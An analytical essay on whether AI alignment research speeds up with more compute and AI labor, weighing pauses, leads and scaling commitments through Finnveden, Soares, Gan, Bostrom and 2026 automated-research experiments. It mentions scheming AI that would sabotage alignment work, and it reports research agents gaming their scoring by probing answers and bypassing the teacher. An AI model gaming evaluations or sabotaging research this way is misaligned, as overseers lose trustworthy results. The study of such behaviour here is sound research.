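# Whether AI alignment can be bought with compute and labor, and what that means for pauses, safety-minded leads and responsible scaling

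## What does it mean to buy alignment with compute and labor?

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when no one can check. A coding agent that cannot fix a faulty program lacks capability, while one that could fix it but instead deletes the tests that the program fails has an alignment problem. The familiar way to steer a model is to have people rate its answers and train it toward the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the standard reason to expect trouble. People will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on human supervision will stop working. Alignment researchers worry most that people will lose control of such systems and end up disempowered or extinct.

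Plans for avoiding that outcome usually require a good deal of alignment research before AI reaches some dangerous level of capability. They therefore depend on how much faster the research goes with more resources, which their advocates often leave unstated. In one year, a developer with a large stock of chips might get through ten years' worth of alignment research, or little more than one.

### What goes into the research

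Alignment research uses compute, labor and calendar time. Compute is processing capacity on the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. An alignment researcher might use it to train small test models or to run a finished model through thousands of trial conversations. Labor is the thinking, coding and checking. People once did all of this themselves, but now share it with AI agents, programs in which a model works through a multi-step task by itself. Calendar time is the months that pass during the work.

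For most of the history of alignment research, money could not buy much labor, because few people knew how to do the work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow. He gives this as a core reason for wanting *automated alignment research*, in which AI agents do most of the work. A company can run as many copies of an agent as its spare chips can hold, so compute now supplies labor too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was already using more than $600 worth of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

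Alignment is *resource-convertible* if adding compute and labor produces alignment progress faster in calendar time. The *speed-up* is the number of months of alignment progress, at the pace of today's human researchers, that a developer makes in one calendar month. A speed-up of 1 means the added resources have made no difference, and a speed-up of 12 means a year's progress takes a month. Activity is a poor guide to the speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure also covers Anthropic's engineering in general, not just its alignment work.

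### Four cases

How large the speed-up can get depends on what limits the research. We can separate four cases. The names are ours, not established terms.

Research is *freely convertible* when progress grows with resources. A chemist screening 100,000 compounds for one that kills a bacterium will finish in about a tenth of the time with ten times as many robots. Some alignment work is like this, such as the search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

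In the *capped* case, progress grows with resources up to a ceiling. If one senior scientist in a laboratory must read every paper before it goes out, hiring more assistants increases output only until the scientist is reading all day. After that, the extra papers wait to be read. The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is that the part of a process that does not get faster limits the whole. If a tenth of the work has to run at human speed, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. At Anthropic, human review of code became a new bottleneck as the company's model Claude wrote more of it.

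A medical trial that follows patients for ten years is *time-bound*, meaning that progress depends mainly on elapsed time. Even if researchers hire more doctors, they can't learn in the second year what the drug does in the tenth. Time-bound alignment work might include watching how a model behaves over a long period of real use, or waiting for outside scientists to debate a safety claim until they broadly agree.

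Finally, research is *model-bound* when it depends on access to more capable models. Astronomers who want to see galaxies too faint for their telescope need a bigger telescope, and more staff or more years with the old one won't help. If some kinds of deception appear only in models far more capable than today's, researchers with only today's models can guess at them but cannot study them directly. This is awkward for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because the more capable models the research needs are also the source of the danger.

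Actual alignment research is surely a mixture, and the mixture may change as AI improves. An average over the whole field can also mislead. If a developer needs both automated tests and a year of observation before it can trust a system, it must still wait the full year even if it runs the tests a hundred times faster.

### Producing research and knowing that it is right

"Progress" can mean more research or justified confidence that the research is correct. If a developer's agents write a thousand alignment papers overnight but nobody can tell which ones describe methods that work, the developer has more research but is no safer. OpenAI adopted the stricter meaning in 2023, when it defined solving the problem to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

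Capability research is easier to buy with compute and labor. A test score usually shows before long whether an idea was any good, and a failed training run costs money, but the team can try again. Some alignment problems also have clear scores, and agents can do well on them. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents far outdid two human researchers, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The harder problem is that an alignment method can look sound on every system people can check and then fail on one they can't.

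The AI systems doing the research may also be untrustworthy. An AI system is *scheming* if it deliberately hides its aims or sabotages work in order to gain power later. A scheming system could do good capabilities research but subtly flawed alignment research, in which case more AI labor would produce more research but make it less reliable. People can guard against this by checking the work, but then their time again limits how much research gets done. A developer can remove that limit through *handoff*, the point at which people let AI systems direct further AI development and safety work without checking each step. The developer first needs good grounds for trusting those systems, and finding them is itself a large piece of alignment research.

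### Three strategies and what they assume

A *lead* is the calendar time a developer or country has before its nearest rival reaches its present capability. *Spending a lead* means slowing or stopping capability work and using that time for safety. Carlsmith, who calls this "burning a lead," points out that the developer gets only as much time as the lead provides. If the lead is only months long, the strategy seems to need a high speed-up, so that those months yield a great deal of alignment progress.

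A *responsible scaling commitment* is a developer's pledge to continue training or deployment past a stated capability only if stated safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. The developer may have to support its decision with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. The approach seems to rely on developers being able to build and verify safeguards about as fast as new capabilities arrive. Otherwise, a company will have to stop for a long time to keep its pledge, even though its competitors have made no such promise.

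A *pause* is a deliberate halt or cap on frontier AI capability across several developers or countries. It seems to require alignment research to keep advancing while capability stands still, which the research could not do if it were mostly model-bound. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to stating this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he asks for slower capability progress, rather than a halt, so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, researchers can do much of the necessary work with the models they already have.

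### The Superalignment pledge

The best-known public example of trying to buy alignment with compute and labor is OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced on July 5, 2023. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than people, and hoped to solve the core technical challenges in that time.

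OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its efforts. To align this first researcher, OpenAI proposed to train it with AI help in judging tasks too hard for people to judge alone, and to search automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the model. As a final test, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. The plan assumes that the automated researcher, once it exists, can turn compute and labor into alignment progress efficiently. It also assumes that the early research doesn't have to wait for more capable models, and OpenAI wrote that it could study many of the problems empirically on the models available at the time.

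The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its roughly 25 members within the company. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute. Management routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One source said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant a fifth of the compute every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". The group published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said its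 more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

Most of the pledged resources never arrived, so the pledge didn't test the conversion assumption. All three strategies can fail either because alignment research can't absorb a large amount of compute or because a company won't provide it.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. In the part of that research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Neither figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's fifth, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. A low share need not mean neglect. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) includes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models.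 If so, extra chips may help alignment mainly by running more agents.

Compute taken away from one capability project does not automatically go to safety. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed, but researchers used more chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

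### Why the question is pressing now

When OpenAI made its pledge, the automated researcher was a plan. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had an automated research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. "Led" means that the model could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. People were involved in every part of the work that Anthropic measured.

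The same agents speed up capability research. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs five years of work and a dangerous level of capability is also five years away. If agents make both kinds of research ten times as fast, both still finish at the same time, in six months. But if the alignment work includes a year of observation that nobody can shorten, it takes at least a year, and the dangerous capability arrives first.

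OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, saying he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (statement reproduced in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Measurements that could settle the matter are scarce. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

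## How much alignment work does a month of extra time buy?

By definition, a calendar month buys as many months of alignment progress as the speed-up. Suppose a developer needs W more months of progress, at the pace of today's human researchers, before it can safely build a dangerous system. If it has T calendar months, then

required speed-up = W / T.

Nobody knows W. As an example, take 360 months, or thirty years of work at today's pace. A developer that spends a six-month lead needs a speed-up of 60, while a ten-year pause needs only 3. Under an open-ended halt, people could carry on at today's pace and finish in thirty years, so a speed-up of 1 is enough. A wrong guess about W changes the answer as much as a wrong guess about T:

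| Time available | W = 36 months | W = 360 months | W = 1,200 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 60 | 200 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 15 | 50 |
| 10 years | less than 1 | 3 | 10 |

These are averages over the whole period. If agents keep improving, a month next year may produce more alignment work than a month this year. If capability stands still and the research is model-bound, each month may produce less than the one before, as researchers run out of things to learn from the available models.

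### Counting simulated researchers

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated what a cautious group of developers could do with a lead. In his scenario, the group keeps pace with its rivals until further progress would carry a significant risk of AI takeover, then stops capability work and uses its AI for alignment work. He assumed a language model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. After training, those chips could run enough copies of the model to produce about 20 million tokens a second (a token is a short word or a piece of one).

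Finnveden then converted tokens into research by assuming that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work, and that they are generated in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each. At 50 tokens a second per stream, a simulated researcher does five seconds of human work every second. It also runs around the clock, while a person works about eight hours a day, so it does 15 months of work in one month. Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would provide the work of 15,000 researchers for 15 months.

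His own assumptions imply more researchers. Each researcher uses ten streams at 50 tokens a second, or 500 tokens a second in total, so 20 million tokens a second would support 40,000 researchers. His more exact figure of 23 million gives 46,000. He seems to have lost a factor of three by counting round-the-clock work when he calculated each researcher's speed but not when he added up the total amount of research. With that corrected, each month of lead would provide at least 600,000 researcher-months, not 225,000.

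That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the 100 tokens, a number Finnveden said he more or less made up. If a second of research took 10,000 tokens, spread over a thousand streams, the same chips would support only 400 researchers. In the other direction, he estimated that a much larger training run, compressed into four months, would leave enough chips for 100 times as many copies.

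Estimating the speed-up from simulated researchers also requires an assumption about how well the work can be divided among them. If today's field has 1,000 full-time researchers, then 40,000 simulated ones, each working at 15 times human speed, can do 600 times as much work. If alignment research divides perfectly, the speed-up is 600, and a six-month lead yields 3,600 months of progress, ten times the 360 months the example needs. If every step has to wait for the one before, the extra researchers add nothing, and the same chips and model give a speed-up of only 15. Six months then yields 90 months of progress, a quarter of what is needed.

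Finnveden named several other things that could go wrong. If people have to supervise the AI's research, the number of supervisors and the speed at which they work will limit how much it can do. If someone steals the model, the lead disappears at once. A developer may be unable to afford such a model without selling access to it, and selling access tends to reveal how the model works. AI systems also have different strengths from people, so some research tasks will be much harder to automate than others. A system might be safe to use before anyone has enough evidence to rely on it. A developer that has done less alignment research beforehand can safely hand over less work to AI, so a lead is worth less to it. Finnveden expected that by the time AI made alignment research more than three times as fast, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be only months or years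 away, and he called this a scary situation to be in.

### The ceiling

Amdahl's law puts a number on the capped case. Let f be the share of the work that cannot go faster, measured by how long it takes at today's pace, and let everything else go S times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/S).

As S grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/f. With f at 5%, making the rest of the work 10 times as fast gives a speed-up of 6.9. A factor of 100 gives 16.8, and a factor of 1,000 gives 19.6. The speed-up never passes 20, so a six-month lead completes at most 120 of the 360 months of work, however many chips the developer owns. With f at 1%, the limit is 100, and the six-month lead is long enough only if the other 99% of the work goes about 150 times as fast.

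A quick test is whether the slow part of the work, f × W, is less than the time available, T. When W is 360 months, the slow share must be under about 1.7% for a six-month lead and under a third for a ten-year pause. If the slow share is 5%, the ten-year pause succeeds as long as the rest of the work goes at least 3.4 times as fast.

The 120-month figure also assumes that the slow steps are spread evenly through the work. If they come at the end, as a long observation period or an outside review would, a developer could finish nearly all of the research and still not know whether to trust it.

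The slow share can shrink as tools improve. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. They can't do this in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to design and test each improvement before building on it. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. When the number of researchers grows faster than these tools improve, the tools limit how fast research can go.

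Trammell names two obstacles in AI research. The first is that some of the computations in a training run must happen in sequence. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a run takes better technology, such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. He is writing about AI research in general, and the numbers for alignment could be better or worse. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find when extra agents mostly duplicate work. Running this experiment on an alignment problem would be one of the more direct ways to estimate the ceiling, at least for problems with a clear score.

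### Does deep insight need serial time?

Nate Soares, coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks alignment requires a lot of work that can't be sped up by adding people. In *a note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other hundred form four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people join in. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, is 26 years away, then bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so gets all 900 years of the divisible work done. On these numbers, a ten-year pause would not be enough either, unless AGI were already many years away.

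Soares draws on the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, could have happened without a researcher going away for years to rework the basic concepts. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough of the technical machinery to see the problem while still young enough to find another approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he argues, five years won't be enough, however many people join. He accepts that some alignment work can be split among many people, especially studying how existing models behave. But he criticizes capability researchers who justify their work by saying it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. In his view, they use up scarce calendar time to get more of the divisible work, which was never the bottleneck.

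One reply is that 25 years of thinking could take much less calendar time. Finnveden's simulated researchers do 15 months of work in a month, so they would finish in 20 months. That fits within a ten-year pause but not a six-month lead. The speedup applies only to thinking, so they would still have to wait for any long experiment to run.

The need to wait for a new generation may also apply only to human researchers, since a developer can start a fresh AI researcher with whatever background it likes. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate as well, because they can begin with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But he points out that copies of one model share its biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If a field is stuck because everyone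 in it looks at the problem the same way, a million copies of one model may be stuck too. Trammell thinks developers can eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says they are much less varied today.

Another reply is that insight depends more on luck than on long gestation. If a few research ideas are worth vastly more than all the others, trying many at once makes it much more likely that someone finds one of them. A reader who simulated this found that the value of the best idea grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The reader granted that Soares is still right if each attempt needs a minimum amount of time to produce results.

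Soares himself anticipates a third reply, that alignment is harder without an advanced artificial mind to study, and that talent and money will pour in once one exists. This is the model-bound case. He answers that the newcomers would add researcher-years but not calendar years, and that the world would have a handful of years at best once it got that close.

Soares has shown that some research has needed long stretches of uninterrupted thought, but not that alignment does. It may be enough to make one generation of AI systems trustworthy and have them work on aligning the next, without any theory as deep as general relativity. But much of the difficulty would then lie in the handoff, and a developer that hands over the work too early cannot count on the AI to report the mistake.

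### From months of work to lower risk

W/T treats alignment as a job that is either finished or not. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) instead models safety research as a stock of knowledge that keeps lowering the danger. Gan, an economist, starts from judgments by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the group's example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way. The group puts that chance at about 40% if outside assessors cap each company's risk.

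Gan models that second case as a 12-month pause. Gan calculates that a month of safety research, at the usual 5% share of a laboratory's compute, would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce the drop from 75% to 40%. This figure is inferred from the forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured it.

The speed of learning has a ceiling in this model too, because a laboratory cannot put more than all of its compute into safety research, and diminishing returns keep that ceiling low. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since researchers also learn from, for example, watching deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety compute. Moving all of the compute into safety research multiplies the usual safety share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. A 12-month pause at the start still reduces the risk to 15%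 if the compute freed from capability research goes to safety, compared with 40% at the usual safety share.

Gan uses the W/T calculation again after adding a risk limit of roughly 1.6% a month for each of three companies. To meet the limit, safety knowledge must make the final system 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the work takes more than 34 months and the plan fails.

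The value of an extra month depends on when it comes. Gan calculates it by multiplying the knowledge the month adds by the danger still to come, then subtracting the danger of running the current model for another month. Early in the 18 months, the current model is fairly harmless and almost all the danger lies ahead. By about month 16, the model is so dangerous that even a month of safety research at the usual share does more harm than good. The best time for a 12-month pause is therefore the very beginning.

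That remains true if better models triple the amount researchers learn per month. The best time to start moves substantially, to month nine, only if half of what they learn early also stops applying to later models. Even then, waiting lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. So the benefit of doing research with stronger models is not, on its own, a reason to wait.

### Bostrom's case for short delays

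In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) favors a short pause late in development. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that everyone dies if superintelligence goes badly, but that if it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching now gives people longer expected lives than never launching, unless the chance of catastrophe is above 97%.

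Waiting has a cost and a benefit. Each year, about one person in 40 dies of ordinary causes and misses the long life that might have followed. Each year of safety work also removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk. At 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Write m₀ for the present death rate (1/40), m₁ for the later one (1/1,400) and P(t) for the risk if people launch in year t. The average person can then expect to live another

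(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁ years.

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the years that follow. If safety work removes a proportion r of the risk each year, people maximize their expected lifespan by launching as soon as the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ − ln(1 − r)). The second column below gives that threshold. The other columns give the best delay for different starting risks, taken from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

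| Risk removed per year | Launch once risk falls to | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
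| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. That is a misprint, which a reader caught by recalculating the table.)

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favor a short delay. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, little is left after 1.7 years. If it removes only 1% a year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. But one person in 40 dies during that year and loses a 50% chance of a very long life, an average loss of about 1.25 points across the whole population. That loss is larger than the gain, so it is better to launch at once. Long delays make sense at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish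 soon.

Both delays are short, but people launch at a risk of about 1% if safety research progresses quickly and at 50% if it progresses slowly, because in the slow case waiting longer would barely help. Anyone who cites Bostrom to show that a brief pause is enough therefore needs to say how fast they think safety research progresses.

Much of that difference comes from the speed-up. Suppose a year of work at today's human pace removes 10% of the risk, and each month of progress removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. With a 20-fold speed-up, a calendar year removes about 88%. If the risk starts at 50%, the speed-up shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to about 1.8 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 1%.

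When progress is slow, the argument for launching quickly also depends heavily on how future life is valued. With a starting risk of 50% and 1% progress, counting each future year of life 3% less than the one before changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch immediately. If extra years of life are worth less to people who already have many, the best choice is to wait 4.4 years. With 90% progress, the best wait is between 1.5 and 1.7 years in all these versions, so the case for a short delay is much more robust when research is fast.

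Bostrom expects the rate to change over time. In a more detailed model, he supposes that researchers learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can study the real system and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall." In one version, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The windfall is fairly modest, since just under half of the risk is gone after the first 16 months.

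With those rates, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. In most cases, the best pause ends exactly when a fast phase ends. If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they often do best to follow Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," by getting there quickly and waiting afterward.

This is the opposite of Gan's result. In Bostrom's model, an AGI that has been built but not launched adds no catastrophic risk while researchers study it. In Gan's, running a powerful model is dangerous every month, so stopping late adds risk. Whether a late pause is a good idea depends heavily on whether developers can contain the system they want to study, and on how much they can learn before they build it.

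### Whose lives the model counts

Bostrom's answers also depend on counting only people who are alive now. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objects that even these people want more than long and pleasant lives; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader remarks that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago.

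A third reader compares two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people die and the other 3% live that long. Bostrom's simplest model ranks the deals equally, though in the second humanity survives and can have descendants. Most people would find even the second deal monstrous. Bostrom replies that 97% is only the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising. He does not call such a risk acceptable, and his later models take more into account.

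In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He is also unimpressed by Bostrom's disclaimer that the analysis recommends no policy, because he holds researchers responsible for what they choose to work out first.

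Bostrom replies to his forum critics that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete view, but regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics that is worth studying separately. He left the analysis that includes future generations for later work, though he notes in the paper that on such a view very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. Some readers defend the restriction. They argue that if more than 10²³ possible future people all count, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing by comparison, including people who will die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured.

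Even a small concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model assuming people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those who come after them. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Immediate launch was no longer best in any case in the basic table, and every delay grew by at least four years. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay was at least 28 years.

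With that much time, the 360 months of work in the example would need a speed-up of only about 1.1. Someone who cares about future generations can therefore plan on slow alignment research, provided the world can hold back AI capabilities for decades. A developer with a six-month lead needs the 60-fold speed-up, however much it cares about future generations.

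## How well have compute and AI labor turned into alignment progress so far?

Nobody has measured a speed-up for alignment research as a whole. Most of the direct evidence comes from a few experiments in 2026, in which researchers gave AI agents one alignment problem, some chips and a way to score their attempts. The agents did very well, but they were working in the part of the field that is easiest to score. In other studies from the same year, similar agents did badly at research that no program could score.

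### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels examples, many of them wrongly. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels and should end up better than its teacher. In the main experiment, each example was a pair of chatbot answers, and the task was to predict which one people would prefer.

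The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days coming up with their own ideas, running experiments and sharing their results and code with one another. Their best method scored 0.97. The nine copies worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including compute for the experiments.

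We can't calculate a speed-up from these numbers because the two researchers stopped at 0.23, and we don't know how long people would have needed to reach 0.97. The researchers were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test.

Results on other tasks are a better check of the methods, and they were mixed. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on math and made coding worse. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise, so there is no sign yet that the experiment improved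 a production model. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues' report, it had scored 0.78 on the original task, not 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial too crudely and that the method could still work.

The agents also cheated. On the math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student pick it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to see which answers were correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Anthropic says the team caught and disqualified the cheating entries.

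When all nine agents started with no particular direction, they soon settled on similar ideas and finished with a bit less than three times the human score. They did much better when each got a different starting point, even a vague one. Trammell's worry that copies of one model share its biases came true with only nine copies, but a short instruction to each was enough to deal with it. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours, though they ran only nine. They expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without gaming them.

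### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task closer to a developer's everyday safety work. The agents had to train a model out of one bad habit without making it worse at other things. The ten habits included deception, inventing facts, revealing private information, seeking power, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

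For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the existing research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven progress. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 10% of three gaps scores 33%, where an ordinary average would give 43%, and a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the trained model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

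Scores rose on all ten failures, but stayed well short of perfect where Chen and colleagues give figures. In one comparison on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% of the gap, compared with 17% when the agents couldn't read one another's results. In another, it closed 29%, compared with 21% without the initial literature review. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly luck.

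The improvements carried over fairly well to new tests and larger models. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up when Chen and colleagues used the agents' methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also held up in nearly all of the automated audits, in which an AI spends up to five turns trying to provoke the bad behavior. But when agents worked against only one benchmark, the results did not generalize. The original models had only about two to seven billion parameters, so even models 4.7 times larger are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. In a separate week-long test, agents reduced all ten failures together in models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

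For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so a team of five cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting chips. One human idea cost up to $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

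The conditions favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The people never learned how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. The agents' winning idea was the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas.

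I put more weight on another result, if only because both sides could iterate. Chen and colleagues started 30 fresh runs from the human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in 30 more. The two groups did about equally well.

 For this kind of work, people seem to add more by building the benchmarks than by suggesting methods.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model improve a stronger one, which developers would need to do for alignment to keep up with capability. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had completed only the first part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 used the same audit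 to develop the data that was used to measure the result, and the audit covers only these ten failures.

The agents could try so many methods because each experiment took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when an agent works for days, and research on those failures would be far slower. Five agents need 30 rounds to make 150 attempts, which means 15 hours of training if each round lasts half an hour and three months if each lasts three days. With more chips, a developer could run all 150 attempts at once, but then no attempt could build on the results of another.

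### Searching for bad behavior

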